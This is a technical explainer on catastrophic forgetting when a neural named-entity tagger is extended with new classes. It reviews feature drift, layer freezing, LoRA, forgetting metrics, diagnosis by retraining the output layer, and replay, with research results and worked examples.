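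The network loses class A at step 19, compared with about step 50 when only the output layer trains. By then A's row has barely changed, at (2.99, −0.01), but A's features have become (−0.03, −1.03). Freezing all three rows doesn't help, because the network then loses A at step 17. The forgetting comes entirely from the change in features. A's row still detects A's old features well, but the network no longer produces them.

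Real networks are less tidy, but their features also move abruptly. Caccia and colleagues introduced new classes in five rounds and measured how far one training step moved the features of stored old examples. The features moved farthest at the start of a round. The researchers explain that the network has not yet learned to separate the new inputs, so these often land near or between the old clusters, and the loss moves the old clusters to separate the two groups. Leaving the old classes out of the loss on new examples made these movements much smaller.

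The drift can also be uneven. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with one linear layer of features and one output layer. Training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. The output layer adapts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly. Stopping early doesn't fix this in their analysis, because the network never does as well on unfamiliar inputs during training as one with frozen features.

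"Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" compares training the whole network with training only the output layer on ten image collections. Training the whole network gave higher average accuracy on pictures like those used in training (85 per cent against 83) but lower accuracy on pictures unlike them (59 per cent against 66). The paper did not test adding classes, but if the new text contains no names of people, those names are in much the same position as the unfamiliar pictures, because they also differ from the training data.

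How much an update disturbs other inputs may depend on how the network arranges its knowledge. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built a small network by hand to compute $y = |x|$, with one weight controlling the slope on both sides of zero. Using only positive inputs, they repeatedly trained this network and ordinary networks that had learned the same curve to a slightly different slope and back. The hand-built network forgot much less about negative inputs. Networks that draw pictures showed the same difference. Too large a change in slope broke even the hand-built network, and nobody yet knows how to train a tagger by ordinary methods so that it arranges its knowledge this way.

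### Why a change spreads along a sentence

In a tagger, drift has a second route, because the features of one word depend on the others. A recurrent layer reads the words $x_t$ in order and keeps a running state,

$$s_t = f(U s_{t-1} + W x_t),$$

with the same matrices $U$ and $W$ at every word. If a training step adjusts $U$ to suit "Baghdad", the adjusted matrix also applies at "U.N." and "Ekeus", and each altered state feeds into the next. Chen and Moschitti's tagger runs one such chain in each direction, so no word is out of reach.

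An attention layer, the main component of BERT, gives position $t$ a weighted average over the whole sentence:

$$u_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\,V x_s.$$

The weights $a_{ts}$ depend on how well the words match. A training step that changes $V$ changes every term in the average at every position. If the layer below produces a different vector for "Baghdad", that vector also enters the average for "Ekeus". The gradient follows the same connections backward, so the loss at "Baghdad" also adjusts how the network processes the words around it.

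Freezing a layer's weights therefore doesn't keep its output fixed. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested this by training an image network on one task, freezing 70 per cent of its units, and training the rest on another task. When Aguilar also cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones, the network kept 57 per cent accuracy on the old task, compared with 33 per cent for gentle training of the whole network. With the connections left in place, freezing carefully chosen units preserved less accuracy on the old task than freezing randomly chosen ones. Such cuts are hard to make in a transformer, the design behind BERT, because every layer reads from and adds to the same running vector for each word.

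### What the old classes need

Training the whole network can separate a new class from O, but it protects the old classes only if the training penalizes forgetting them, through labels, stored examples or an extra term in the loss. Chen and Moschitti's tagger forgot little because its new text still had labels for the old types, while the BERT tagger that Zheng, Qiu and Ma kept training without such labels forgot nearly everything.

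Filling in missing labels with the old tagger counteracts drift as well as damage to the output rows, because a corrected label for "Ekeus" pulls that word's features back towards the person row. *Exploring Stability-Plasticity Trade-offs for Continual Named Entity Recognition* also fills in labels this way.

### Which layers change most

Ramasesh and colleagues looked at whether drift is confined to a few layers in three types of image network, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Each network learned five of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset and then the other five.

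They first compared each block of layers before and after the second round of training, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high if two sets of features arrange the same images in the same way, even if one set is a rotated or rescaled version of the other. By this measure, the features in the lower blocks changed little, while those in the blocks near the output changed a lot.

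They then froze blocks during the second round, starting from the bottom. Freezing the lowest few made almost no difference to accuracy on the new classes, which is often given as a reason to freeze them. Doing so saves computation but does little to prevent forgetting, because those blocks would hardly have changed anyway.

In a last, more direct test after the second round, Ramasesh and colleagues reset some blocks to the weights they had after the first. Resetting the highest blocks recovered much of the lost accuracy on the first five classes, far more than resetting the same number of the lowest blocks. The lower blocks had barely changed, so restoring the upper ones nearly restored the old network. Making the network wider, across roughly a tenfold range of size, hardly changed how much it forgot.

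This result only partly applies to the tagger, because each group of five classes had its own output layer. The second round never changed the first group's rows, and those classes never competed with the new ones, so all the forgetting came from drift. Ramasesh and colleagues found the same pattern with one shared output layer, but in their sequence the list of classes stayed the same and only the pictures within each class changed. In a tagger with a new location row, damage to the output rows adds to any drift in the upper layers.

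### Partial freezing in transformers

Recent experiments on transformers agree that freezing most of the network is not enough if the top can still move. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* trained BERT on four language tasks in a row. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

| Part of BERT that trained | Average forgetting |
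|---|---|
| All 12 layers | 19.9 |
| Top two layers | 14.8 |
| Top layer | 13.2 |
| Top layer without its attention | 5.2 |
| None, only the output layers | 3.1 |

Freezing ten of the twelve layers removed only about a quarter of the forgetting. Freezing the last layer's attention as well removed most of the rest. This fits the explanation that attention spreads changes, but according to the paper it doesn't prove that attention is the cause. The first row comes from a separate set of runs, so the comparison with it is rough. The tasks had separate output layers here too.

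Attention has a less special role in Aguilar's results for language models. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, learned 150 invented facts at a learning rate high enough to cause heavy forgetting. Its accuracy on the worst of three multiple-choice tests fell from 58 per cent before training to 26 per cent afterwards, about what guessing would give. With all the attention layers frozen, accuracy after training was still only 36 per cent. Also freezing 35 per cent of the weights in the remaining feed-forward layers raised it to 43 per cent when those weights were chosen at random, and to 50 per cent when they were chosen by how much a change in each would disturb the layers' output. The model learned about 99 per cent of the facts in every case.

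So it matters which weights are trained as well as how many, and they need not be chosen by block. But learning isolated facts requires little of the lower layers. Distinguishing a type of name that the old tagger had learned to ignore may require changing weights that such a method would freeze.

The choice of which blocks to freeze depends on where the network starts to separate the classes. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a vision transformer that looks for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Astronomers trained it on simulated images, then froze the earlier blocks and retrained the rest on real images. To decide which blocks to freeze, they trained a small classifier on the output of each block. Its accuracy stayed below 80 per cent through block 8, rose to 92 per cent at block 9 and was above 95 per cent from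 block 10 onward.

### A captioner with a growing vocabulary

*ContCap* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2019) froze each half of an image-captioning network in turn while adding new outputs. The encoder, a convolutional network, turns a picture into features, and the decoder, a recurrent network, writes the caption word by word. The decoder's output layer has one row per word, so describing new subjects with new words requires new rows.

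They trained it on pictures of 19 kinds of object and then added pictures of people. After they fine-tuned the whole network, it captioned a picture of a black dog lying on grass as a little boy with a frisbee. In other tests they added five classes, either together or one at a time. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human captions and give more weight to informative words.

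| | Person added: old / new | Five added together: old / new | Five added in turn: old / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 9.4 / 43.6 | 9.8 / 54.2 | 4.5 / 13.2 |
| Encoder frozen | 14.3 / 40.4 | 15.6 / 43.4 | 7.8 / 19.2 |
| Decoder frozen, except new rows | 16.3 / 26.3 | 20.8 / 38.0 | 9.9 / 12.3 |

Freezing either half helped the old classes somewhat, the decoder more than the encoder. Freezing the decoder also hurt the new class most when only people were added, because the decoder had to describe them with sentence patterns learned from classes such as bicycles and cows. The scores on the old classes are all low, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that freezing doesn't help much, since training can still push the unfrozen half strongly towards the new pictures.

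This fits both mechanisms. Freezing the encoder keeps the features of a dog fixed, but the new captions don't mention dogs, so training lowers the decoder's rows for words that no longer appear. Freezing the decoder preserves those rows, but the encoder's features drift away from them.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Deep Visualization*, Nguyen (2020) looked for the parts of the encoder that had forgotten and froze only those.

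### Lower learning rates for the lower layers

A layer can be trained slowly, as a compromise between freezing it and training it fully. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, divided the learning rate by 2.6 for each layer down from the top. This suited their three-layer recurrent network, but in BERT, which has twelve layers, it would make the bottom layer's rate about 95,000 times smaller than the output layer's, effectively freezing the bottom layer.

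*How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) therefore reduced the learning rate much more gently. Multiplying it by 0.95 for each layer down cut the error on film reviews only from 5.42 to 5.40 per cent. The overall rate mattered far more, as training worked at 0.00002 but failed to converge at 0.0004. But this study was concerned with the loss of what BERT learned in pretraining, and measured that loss only through performance on the new task.

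The evidence on old classes comes from experiments with vision transformers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *SLCA++* that earlier comparisons trained the whole network at one fairly high learning rate, such as 0.005, and found that sequential training performed very poorly. They lowered the rate to 0.0001 for the lower layers and raised it to 0.01 for the output layer. Accuracy improved by more than 40 per cent on two image collections whose classes arrived in groups, but was still 4.4 per cent below joint training on one collection and 7.8 per cent below on the other.

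The method relies on pretraining strong enough that the features need only small adjustments. It would not help a tagger trained from scratch whose features do not distinguish place names from ordinary words. It also leaves the output layer biased towards recent classes, which Zhang and colleagues correct in a separate step after training, using the stored distribution of each class's features.

### Training the output layer first

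The push on the features is largest when the new row is wrong, as it is at the start. Training the output layer alone first therefore avoids large, badly aimed changes to the lower layers. In the two-feature example, the first push on each of C's features has a size of 1.46 when C's row is (0, 0), but only 0.21 when the row is already (2, 2), which classifies everything correctly.

Kumar and colleagues tested this two-stage schedule on their ten image collections. It scored about 1 point higher on familiar pictures and 10 points higher on unfamiliar ones than fine-tuning the full network from the start, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Full training can still beat output-only training on unfamiliar inputs if the pretrained features are poor or the new inputs are very close to the training data. In one case where the new inputs were that close, the two-stage schedule still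 did better than both.

Ramasesh and colleagues similarly found that training only the new output layer for up to five passes, before training the whole network, reduced forgetting in all three network types and barely hurt performance on the new task. They suggest that without this step, the new output layer and the rest of the network adapt to each other in a way that harms performance on the old task.

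Neither study had old and new classes in one softmax, so the schedule needs changing for the tagger. If all rows train during the first stage, the tagger forgets the old types, as described earlier. It is safer to train only the new rows at first, along with O if needed, and to stop as soon as the tagger labels the new types well on held-out text. The second stage still needs labels for the old types or a loss term that protects them, because the features start to change once the lower layers train.

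### Gradual unfreezing

Howard and Ruder also proposed unfreezing the layers one at a time. They train the top layer for one pass over the data, then unfreeze the next layer down and train both for another pass, and so on until all the layers are training. The lowest layers, which hold the most general knowledge, train for the shortest time.

*FinBERT* (2019) tested such measures on a BERT model that classifies the tone of financial news. Without them, the model did best after one pass through the training data and then began to overfit. Gradual unfreezing was the most useful technique tried. Using lower learning rates for lower layers without gradual unfreezing did worse than a schedule that only raised and then lowered the overall learning rate.

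This is good evidence for small data sets and one new task, but keeping old classes is a slightly different problem. Gradual unfreezing ends with every layer training, and it releases the upper layers first, where Ramasesh and colleagues found most of the drift. It may therefore give the lower layers less time to drift while doing little about drift in the upper ones. For an existing tagger, it makes most sense to stop unfreezing when the score on held-out place names stops improving.

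### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps a large weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so the layer uses $W + BA$. With 768 input and output features and a rank of 8, the adapter has 12,288 weights, and the full matrix has 589,824. The layer can still change, but the change $BA$ has rank at most 8.

In the BERT experiments with four tasks, adapters on two matrices in every layer reduced average forgetting from 19.9 to 0.6 points. The adapters also learned less, so their final average accuracy was 59.5 per cent, compared with 64.5 for full training, even though full training forgot more. Average forgetting can also hide large losses on individual tasks. In a six-task version, it was 5.6 points, but accuracy on paraphrase recognition fell by about 36 points.

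Freezing selected weights also limits change, and can preserve old accuracy better than adapters do. On a smaller Qwen model, Aguilar kept 6 points more of the old accuracy by freezing selected weights than by using LoRA, and the model learned the new facts about equally well either way. Combining approaches may work better. Zhang and colleagues added low-rank updates to their slow training of the lower layers, which cut trainable weights from 85.8 million to 0.64 million and kept accuracy about the same or better.

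The adapter leaves the old weights unchanged, so removing it and the new rows restores the old tagger exactly, provided the old rows stayed frozen. But the adapter has to be active for the tagger to recognise locations, and it then also changes the features of persons and organisations in the same sentence. It suits cases where the features need a modest adjustment. Person and organisation names still need correct labels or some other protection while the adapter trains.

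## Measuring the loss and finding which layers caused it

Whichever layers are trained, measuring forgetting requires scoring the tagger before and after the update on text it did not train on. The test text needs correct labels for all four types of name, even if the new training text labels only locations. If persons are unlabeled in the test text, every person the tagger finds counts as a mistake, so a tagger that has forgotten persons can outscore one that still finds them.

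### Scores for each class

The damage is often uneven, so each class needs its own score. The French tagger described earlier lost 21 points of F1 on locations in one update and fewer than 5 on organisations. A confusion matrix adds detail. It has a row for each correct label and a column for each predicted label, and each cell counts how often that combination occurred. Here is an invented one for the tagger after it has learned locations, with 100 words of each kind:

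| Correct label | Person | Organisation | Miscellaneous | Location | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 35 |
| Organisation | 4 | 40 | 3 | 38 | 15 |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | 4 | 30 | 24 | 40 |
| Location | 1 | 5 | 1 | 83 | 10 |
| O | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 92 |

The tagger labels 40 per cent of the old-class words correctly. Of its 180 errors on them, 90 are words labelled O, 72 are words labelled as locations, and only 18 are words given the wrong old type. If the new text labelled old names O, the tagger should label many of them O, as it does with the persons here. It may label organisations as locations because the location row scores too high on everything, or because the features barely separate the two types (a football club may share its city's name). *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of methods for images, lists bias towards the latest classes and confusion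 between classes learned at different times as separate causes of forgetting. The confusion matrix alone is often not enough to distinguish them.

Researchers usually condense such results into a few numbers. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the score on the $j$-th group of classes after the network has trained on group $k$. In the running example, group 1 is the three old types and group 2 is location. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting as the drop from the best score the network ever had on a group, averaged over the earlier groups:

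$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\Big(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\Big).$$

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), compares the current score with the one right after the network learned the group:

$$B_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\big(a_{k,j} - a_{j,j}\big).$$

Backward transfer is negative if later training hurt the earlier groups and positive if it helped. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, the score on the first group is 70, 80, 60 and 50 after four successive rounds. Forgetting is 30 points, measured from the peak of 80, but backward transfer is −20, measured from the initial 70. After a single update, the two numbers differ only in sign. When Chen and Moschitti's English tagger fell from 91.35 to 90.83 on the old types, its forgetting was 0.52 and its backward transfer was −0.52.

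Neither number covers the new classes. For those, Chaudhry and colleagues define intransigence, the failure to learn something new, as

$$I_k = a^*_k - a_{k,k},$$

where $a^*_k$ is the score on group $k$ of a network trained jointly on all the data up to that point. The French tagger, trained with its old name rows frozen, had an intransigence of 2.8 points on phone numbers and 24.1 on customer IDs, so this number also needs splitting by class. It can be high when forgetting is almost zero: output-only training in the sound experiments of Casciotti and Mesaros lost 0.5 points on old classes but had an intransigence of 5.5 on AudioSet and 7.9 on FSD50K.

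### How an overall score hides both failures

Many papers first report average accuracy, $A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} a_{k,j}$. A network that scores 90% on the old group and 10% on the new one has the same average as a network that scores 10% and 90%, although the first failed to learn the new group and the second forgot nearly all of the old one.

Overall scores in real results can be almost as misleading, because they can hide poor performance on the added class. In the segmentation study with spare output rows described earlier, Zhang and colleagues list scores for many methods that add one class to a network trained on 19. A method that merges old and new weights scores 74.7 overall but 12.2 on the added class. Another, called ALIFE, scores 75.3 overall and 49.4 on the added class. The overall score averages 21 classes, including background, so complete failure on the new one lowers it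 by only a few points.

Averaging accuracy over the rounds of training can also hide poor accuracy on some classes. *PASS++* (2024) discusses an earlier method, SSRE, which does well on accuracy averaged over ten rounds of adding classes but reached only 44.3 per cent on the five classes added last, compared with 78.8 per cent for PASS++.

Accuracy over all words is a poor measure for a tagger, because labelling every word O (not part of a name) gets 83 per cent of the CoNLL training text right. F1 pooled over all names avoids this problem but gives more weight to common types. Miscellaneous names make up about 13 per cent of the name words in that text, so a tagger could forget the whole type and still have a respectable pooled score.

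### Why joint training is the reference

Comparing the extended tagger only with the old one blames forgetting for losses that come simply from having more classes to confuse.

Adding an output class may have lowered accuracy in a network that reads RNA. In *De novo basecalling of RNA modifications at single molecule and nucleotide resolution*, Cruciani, Delgado-Tejedor and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify the four standard bases and m6A from the electric signal. Its output matched the reference sequence at 88.9 per cent of positions, compared with 91.1 per cent for the standard network, which identifies only the four bases. They attribute the difference to the added m6A class, which is plausible, but the training data also differed. The standard network was trained on natural RNA from humans, yeast and a bacterium, and the new one mainly on human sequences. Training both kinds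 of network on the same data would show how much the extra class lowers accuracy.

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, tried to measure forgetting without counting the growing difficulty of choosing among more classes. When they scored a network on the classes it knew at an earlier stage, they ignored the outputs added since. They taught an image network 100 classes in ten groups and kept 20 images of each old class for further training. Forgetting was 28.8 points by the usual formula and 0.4 with the later outputs ignored. When they kept only two images per class, the figures were 81.6 and 4.0.

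The same calculation is easy for the tagger by ignoring the location scores and measuring how well it still finds persons, organisations and miscellaneous names. But ignoring the new outputs also hides any bias towards them, which is a real fault that further training can repair. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues had already reduced this bias by retraining the output layer on equal numbers of images per class. They found almost no forgetting by their measure, but their network still scored only 40.6 per cent over all 100 classes, against 66.8 per cent when they kept all the old images. Comparison with a jointly trained network counts this whole shortfall and leaves out only the loss that is unavoidable because the problem is harder.

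Joint training on more classes can raise the score on old ones. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, trained image networks jointly on 500 classes, then 600, and so on up to 1,000. The features became better for recognising the first 500 classes as more were added. For such a network, an update that left the score on old classes unchanged would still fall short of joint training.

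Training the full reference network requires the old data, which may be gone. Chaudhry and colleagues accept an approximation when training the full reference takes too many resources. For the tagger, that could mean labelling a moderate amount of text with all four types and training a copy of the old tagger on it. This gives a rougher reference score, which is probably too low if the sample is small.

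### Retraining the output layer as a test

To measure how much of the loss lies in the output layer, you can freeze the extended tagger's lower layers, discard its output layer, and train a new one on text labeled with all the types. The features are the same as before, so any improvement on held-out text comes from the new output layer. The information needed to recover the rest of the loss is missing from the features, at least in a form that an output layer can use.

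Suppose the old tagger labelled 90 per cent of the old-class words correctly and the extended one labels 40 per cent correctly, as in the invented matrix. With a retrained output layer it reaches 80, and a jointly trained tagger reaches 85. The drop of 50 points then splits up as follows:

$$90 - 40 = \underbrace{(80-40)}_{\text{output layer}} + \underbrace{(85-80)}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{(90-85)}_{\text{harder problem}}$$

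The output layer accounts for 40 points of the 45-point gap to joint training, and the features account for the other 5. A further 5 points of the original 90 are out of reach even with joint training, because the network now has four types to tell apart. Protecting the lower layers better could recover about 5 points at most, so the effort should go into the output layer.

The same calculation works for the new class. The matrix gives 83 per cent for locations. If retraining the output layer raises that only to 84 and joint training reaches 92, then 8 of the 9 missing points are due to the features. Training the output layer for longer would not recover those 8 points, and the lower layers would have to learn more about place names.

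The test needs labelled examples of the old classes, which may not have been available during the update. Kim and Han, who used the full data of all 1,000 classes, point out that doing so breaks the rules of learning in stages and is acceptable only as a diagnosis. The test also needs enough examples, because too few would make the features look more damaged than they are. The output layers that Lesort and colleagues trained on frozen features did clearly worse with 500 images than with the full set. Retraining the old tagger's output layer on the same sample as the test, as a control, shows how much the small sample lowers the score.

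A loss that can be repaired in the output layer may have been caused by changes in the layers below. In the two-feature example with trainable lower layers, the output-layer row for class A hardly moved, and the network forgot A because A's features moved. The features of A, B and C ended up at about (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), a mirror image of where they started. A new output layer could separate them perfectly, so the test would assign the whole loss to the output layer, even though the change in the features caused it.

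To find the cause, one can put the old tagger's output rows back on top of the new tagger's lower layers and restrict predictions to the old labels. If the old scores return, the rows had moved; otherwise, the features have drifted away from the rows. Ramasesh and colleagues did the same for blocks of lower layers by resetting them to their earlier weights.

### Where the loss lay in image networks

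Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, used the test to check for a suspected problem in the output layer. They taught a network 100 classes of small images in five groups of 20. To reduce forgetting, they kept 2,000 images from old classes and trained the network to copy the previous network's outputs. Accuracy still fell quickly with each group, and the confusion matrix after the last group showed a strong bias towards the newest 20 classes.

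Wu and colleagues then froze the feature layers and retrained the output layer on all the images, old and new. Accuracy over the 100 classes rose by about 20 percentage points but stayed below the accuracy of a network trained on everything from the start. They attributed the remaining gap to the features. This result led them to propose a small layer that corrects the output scores. Their method is one of those that store old examples.

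*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) reports that networks trained without any protection often lose little by this kind of test. But a high score with a retrained output layer doesn't prove that the network remembers anything about the old classes. Its features may be good for them because of what it learned from other classes. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore measure the loss as a share of what the network gained by learning the group:

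$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{later}}}{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}},$$

where $s_{\text{before}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$ are the scores on the group just before and just after the network trains on it, and $s_{\text{later}}$ is the score after further rounds. Suppose the features support a score of 60 on a group before the network trains on it, 90 right afterwards and 80 some rounds later. The loss is only 10 points, but it is a third of the 30 points gained.

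Hess and colleagues trained a network from random weights on 19 groups of five image classes in sequence, and measured forgetting in its features by retraining an output layer for each group. The features lost nearly everything they had gained from a group, much as the network's own outputs did. The first few groups seemed to be an exception, so Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one group left out. By the end, its features were almost as good for the missing group as the first network's. The knowledge that seemed to be retained from the early groups was therefore mostly general, and any of the groups could have supplied it.

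For repairing a tagger, the quality of its features matters more than their origin, because a new output layer works equally well on good features wherever they came from. Their origin matters more for predicting what the next update will do.

Kim and Han also found damage to the features. Their network learned 500 classes of photographs and then five groups of 100, with 20 stored images of each old class. After plain fine-tuning on the first new group, an output layer retrained on the fine-tuned features did much worse over all 1,000 classes than one trained on the original features. The early layers had stayed similar and the later ones had changed a lot, as Ramasesh and colleagues also found.

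The test also showed the opposite failure in five methods that protect old classes, whose features lost little but also improved little. With a retrained output layer, each method's score stayed almost flat over the five rounds, while that of the jointly trained networks rose steadily. A method that added a new feature extractor for each group did keep improving, but its network grew with every round.

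### Segmentation networks that kept most of what they knew

Zhang and colleagues got a more favourable result from networks pretrained on large image collections. They tested a convolutional network, ResNet101, and a stronger network, the transformer Swin-B, on the image datasets Pascal VOC (20 object classes) and ADE20K (150). They added classes in eight schedules. As is usual in segmentation, the new images had labels only for the new classes.

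Under plain fine-tuning, the networks seemed to forget almost everything. After learning ten Pascal classes together and ten more one at a time, Swin-B scored 6.0 overall, compared with 80.1 for joint training. After each round, Zhang and colleagues froze a copy of the network and trained a new output layer on all the classes. With this new layer, scores stayed high and roughly level from round to round, although ResNet101 dropped slightly after the first round on Pascal and both networks dropped modestly on ADE20K.

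They then measured how the output rows had moved relative to the features. For each class they averaged the features of its pixels, and they took the cosine of the angle between each row and each of these averages. The change in the cosines from the round in which the network learned a class to a later round is what they call the moving distance:

$$\text{MD} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\cos\nolimits_{\text{later}}(\mu_m, w_n) - \cos\nolimits_{\text{then}}(\mu_m, w_n)\big|,$$

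where $\mu_m$ is the average for class $m$ and $w_n$ the row of class $n$. The network's own rows moved a long way, and those of the freshly trained output layers stayed close to their original positions.

This suggested a three-step remedy of freezing the lower layers, freezing the old rows too, and adding spare rows for classes still to come. The table shows each step on the schedule with ten single-class rounds. The scores cover the first ten classes plus background, the ten added classes, and all of them together.

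| Training | ResNet101: first / added / all | Swin-B: first / added / all |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.4 / 0.8 / 3.7 | 6.3 / 5.7 / 6.0 |
| Lower layers frozen | 27.7 / 3.9 / 16.4 | 26.0 / 6.0 / 16.5 |
| Old rows frozen as well | 34.2 / 31.5 / 32.9 | 54.8 / 48.9 / 52.0 |
| Spare rows added | 51.7 / 36.3 / 44.4 | 62.5 / 53.0 / 58.0 |
| Best earlier method | 43.0 / 35.2 / 39.3 | 65.2 / 35.8 / 51.2 |
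| Joint training | 78.8 / 77.7 / 78.3 | 80.4 / 79.7 / 80.1 |

Freezing only the lower layers did not prevent most of the loss, as one would expect if the output-layer rows were changing. Freezing the old rows gave the largest gain, especially with Swin-B. The full method also took less than half the training time of a leading alternative.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with sixteen earlier methods and describe it as competitive or better. With Swin-B, where the comparison covered only a handful of methods, it had the best overall score on five of the eight schedules. With ResNet101, it was best only on the schedule in the table. It was well behind on some others, such as when five classes were added to 15 in a single round, where it scored 64.5 against 72.8.

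Most of the shortfall was on new classes. On that same schedule, Swin-B with the remedy scored 81.1 on the old classes, equal to joint training, but 57.7 on the new ones, compared with 70.8 for the best competing method and 76.7 for joint training. The frozen features preserved performance on the old classes but were not quite good enough for the model to learn the new ones well.

Large-scale pretraining probably explains much of why the features survived. The fresh output layers covered all the classes, including ones the network had not trained on yet, and their score barely changed as training reached those classes. So most of the useful features must have been there before any classes were added. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers gained no new knowledge from fine-tuning.

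Their comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Swin-B and ResNet101 also differ in design. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) more directly compare networks trained from random weights with networks trained from pretrained ones. They call a drop in the network's own score shallow forgetting, and a drop in the score with a retrained output layer deep forgetting. Pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting. The gap between shallow and deep forgetting was large when all classes shared one output layer and much smaller when each group of classes had its own.

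A tagger built on BERT resembles these pretrained networks, so its output layer is the first thing to check after careless fine-tuning. Chen and Moschitti's recurrent tagger, which learned mostly from a few thousand news sentences, is closer to the networks that Hess and colleagues trained from random weights. Its features may also be damaged, in which case a new output layer would recover only part of the lost performance.

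## Replaying old examples

Replay, or rehearsal, mixes some labelled examples of the old classes with examples of the new classes in each round of training. Retraining the output layer after the update also requires labelled old examples, but they help more during the update, when they can limit damage to the features as well.

In the two-feature example with frozen features, three steps of training on class C left an input of class A with scores of 2.06 for A and 1.88 for C, and a fourth step made the network classify it as C. If the fourth step uses an example of A instead, the network gives A a probability of 0.53 and C a probability of 0.44, so the step raises A's score on such inputs by 0.47 and lowers C's by 0.44. A's lead grows from 0.19 to 1.10. Before any training on C, the same example would have raised A's score by only 0.09, because the correction grows as the probability of the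 old class falls.

Replay also trains the tagger to compare old and new scores, which text with only locations does not. For example, a replayed sentence about Ekeus trains it to score a person's name higher for person than for location. If the lower layers are training too, the sentence also counteracts drift, as a corrected label would.

Rebuffi and colleagues measured how much stored examples help on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, when at most 2,000 images can be stored. When classes arrived two at a time, a network protected only by replay averaged 57.0 per cent accuracy over the rounds, compared with 11.7 per cent for one protected only by distillation. When the classes arrived in two halves, replay averaged 61.5 per cent and distillation 64.5 per cent. Replay therefore helped most over a long series of updates.

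### How many examples to keep, and which

Castro et al. (2018), in *End-to-End Incremental Learning*, tried both a fixed total number of stored examples, which leaves fewer per class as classes are added, and a fixed number per class, which makes the store grow. Rebuffi and colleagues used a fixed total and found that accuracy was higher when the total was larger.

Methods that replay old images store the images rather than their features, because the features go out of date when the lower layers change. Freezing the lower layers would prevent this, but a tagger would still gain nothing from storing features, because the 768 features of one word take about 3,000 bytes and the word itself takes only a few.

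To choose the examples, Rebuffi and colleagues use a procedure called herding, which approximates the average feature vector $\mu$ of the class. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of an example, the $k$-th choice is

$$p_k = \arg\min_x \Big\lVert \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big(h(x) + \sum_{j<k} h(p_j)\Big) \Big\rVert.$$

The first choice is the example nearest the class average $\mu$. Each later choice brings the average of all the chosen examples as close to $\mu$ as possible, so an example on one side of $\mu$ tends to follow one on the other side. The examples are ranked in the order they were chosen. When the store has to shrink, the program deletes examples from the end of the list, and the average of those that remain is still close to $\mu$. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) describes a simpler variant that keeps the examples nearest the average, which may leave out unusual members of the class.

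Herding has little advantage over choosing at random. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with five groups of 20 classes, final accuracy was 56.7 per cent with herding and 55.6 per cent with random choice. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) found no significant difference and suggests this is because the features change as the network trains on further classes, so the chosen images no longer match the average. Random choice within each class is therefore a sensible default. For a tagger, it helps to draw sentences separately for each type, so that a rare type such as miscellaneous names is represented.

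### Mixing the batches

According to *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026), the usual practice is to draw half of each batch from the stored examples so that stored and new examples have equal weight.

The effect of replay depends on how many old images are stored and how often the network sees them. The last round of Wu and colleagues' experiment had 2,000 stored images from 80 old classes and 10,000 images from 20 new classes, 500 for each. If all the images were shuffled together, one in six would be old. If half of each batch came from the store, the network would see each stored image five times as often as each new one, but each new class would still appear four times as often as each old one. For all 100 classes to appear equally often, the network would have to see each stored image 20 times as often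 as each new one, which makes it easier to memorise the stored images without learning their classes in general.

### What to store for a tagger

A tagger must replay whole sentences, because the features of "Ekeus" depend on the words around it. Ma and colleagues keep five example words per class, each with its sentence, and label every other word in the sentence O, meaning "not a name". If training treated those O labels as correct, a sentence stored for "Ekeus" would train the tagger to label "U.N." and "Baghdad" as O.

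Even sentences with all their original labels have this problem, because those labels mark every location as O. The simplest fix is to label the locations in the stored sentences by hand, which is quick for a few hundred sentences. Leaving doubtful O positions out of the loss also works, but the sentences then provide fewer examples of ordinary words. When another type is added later, sentences from the first update need the same treatment for that type.

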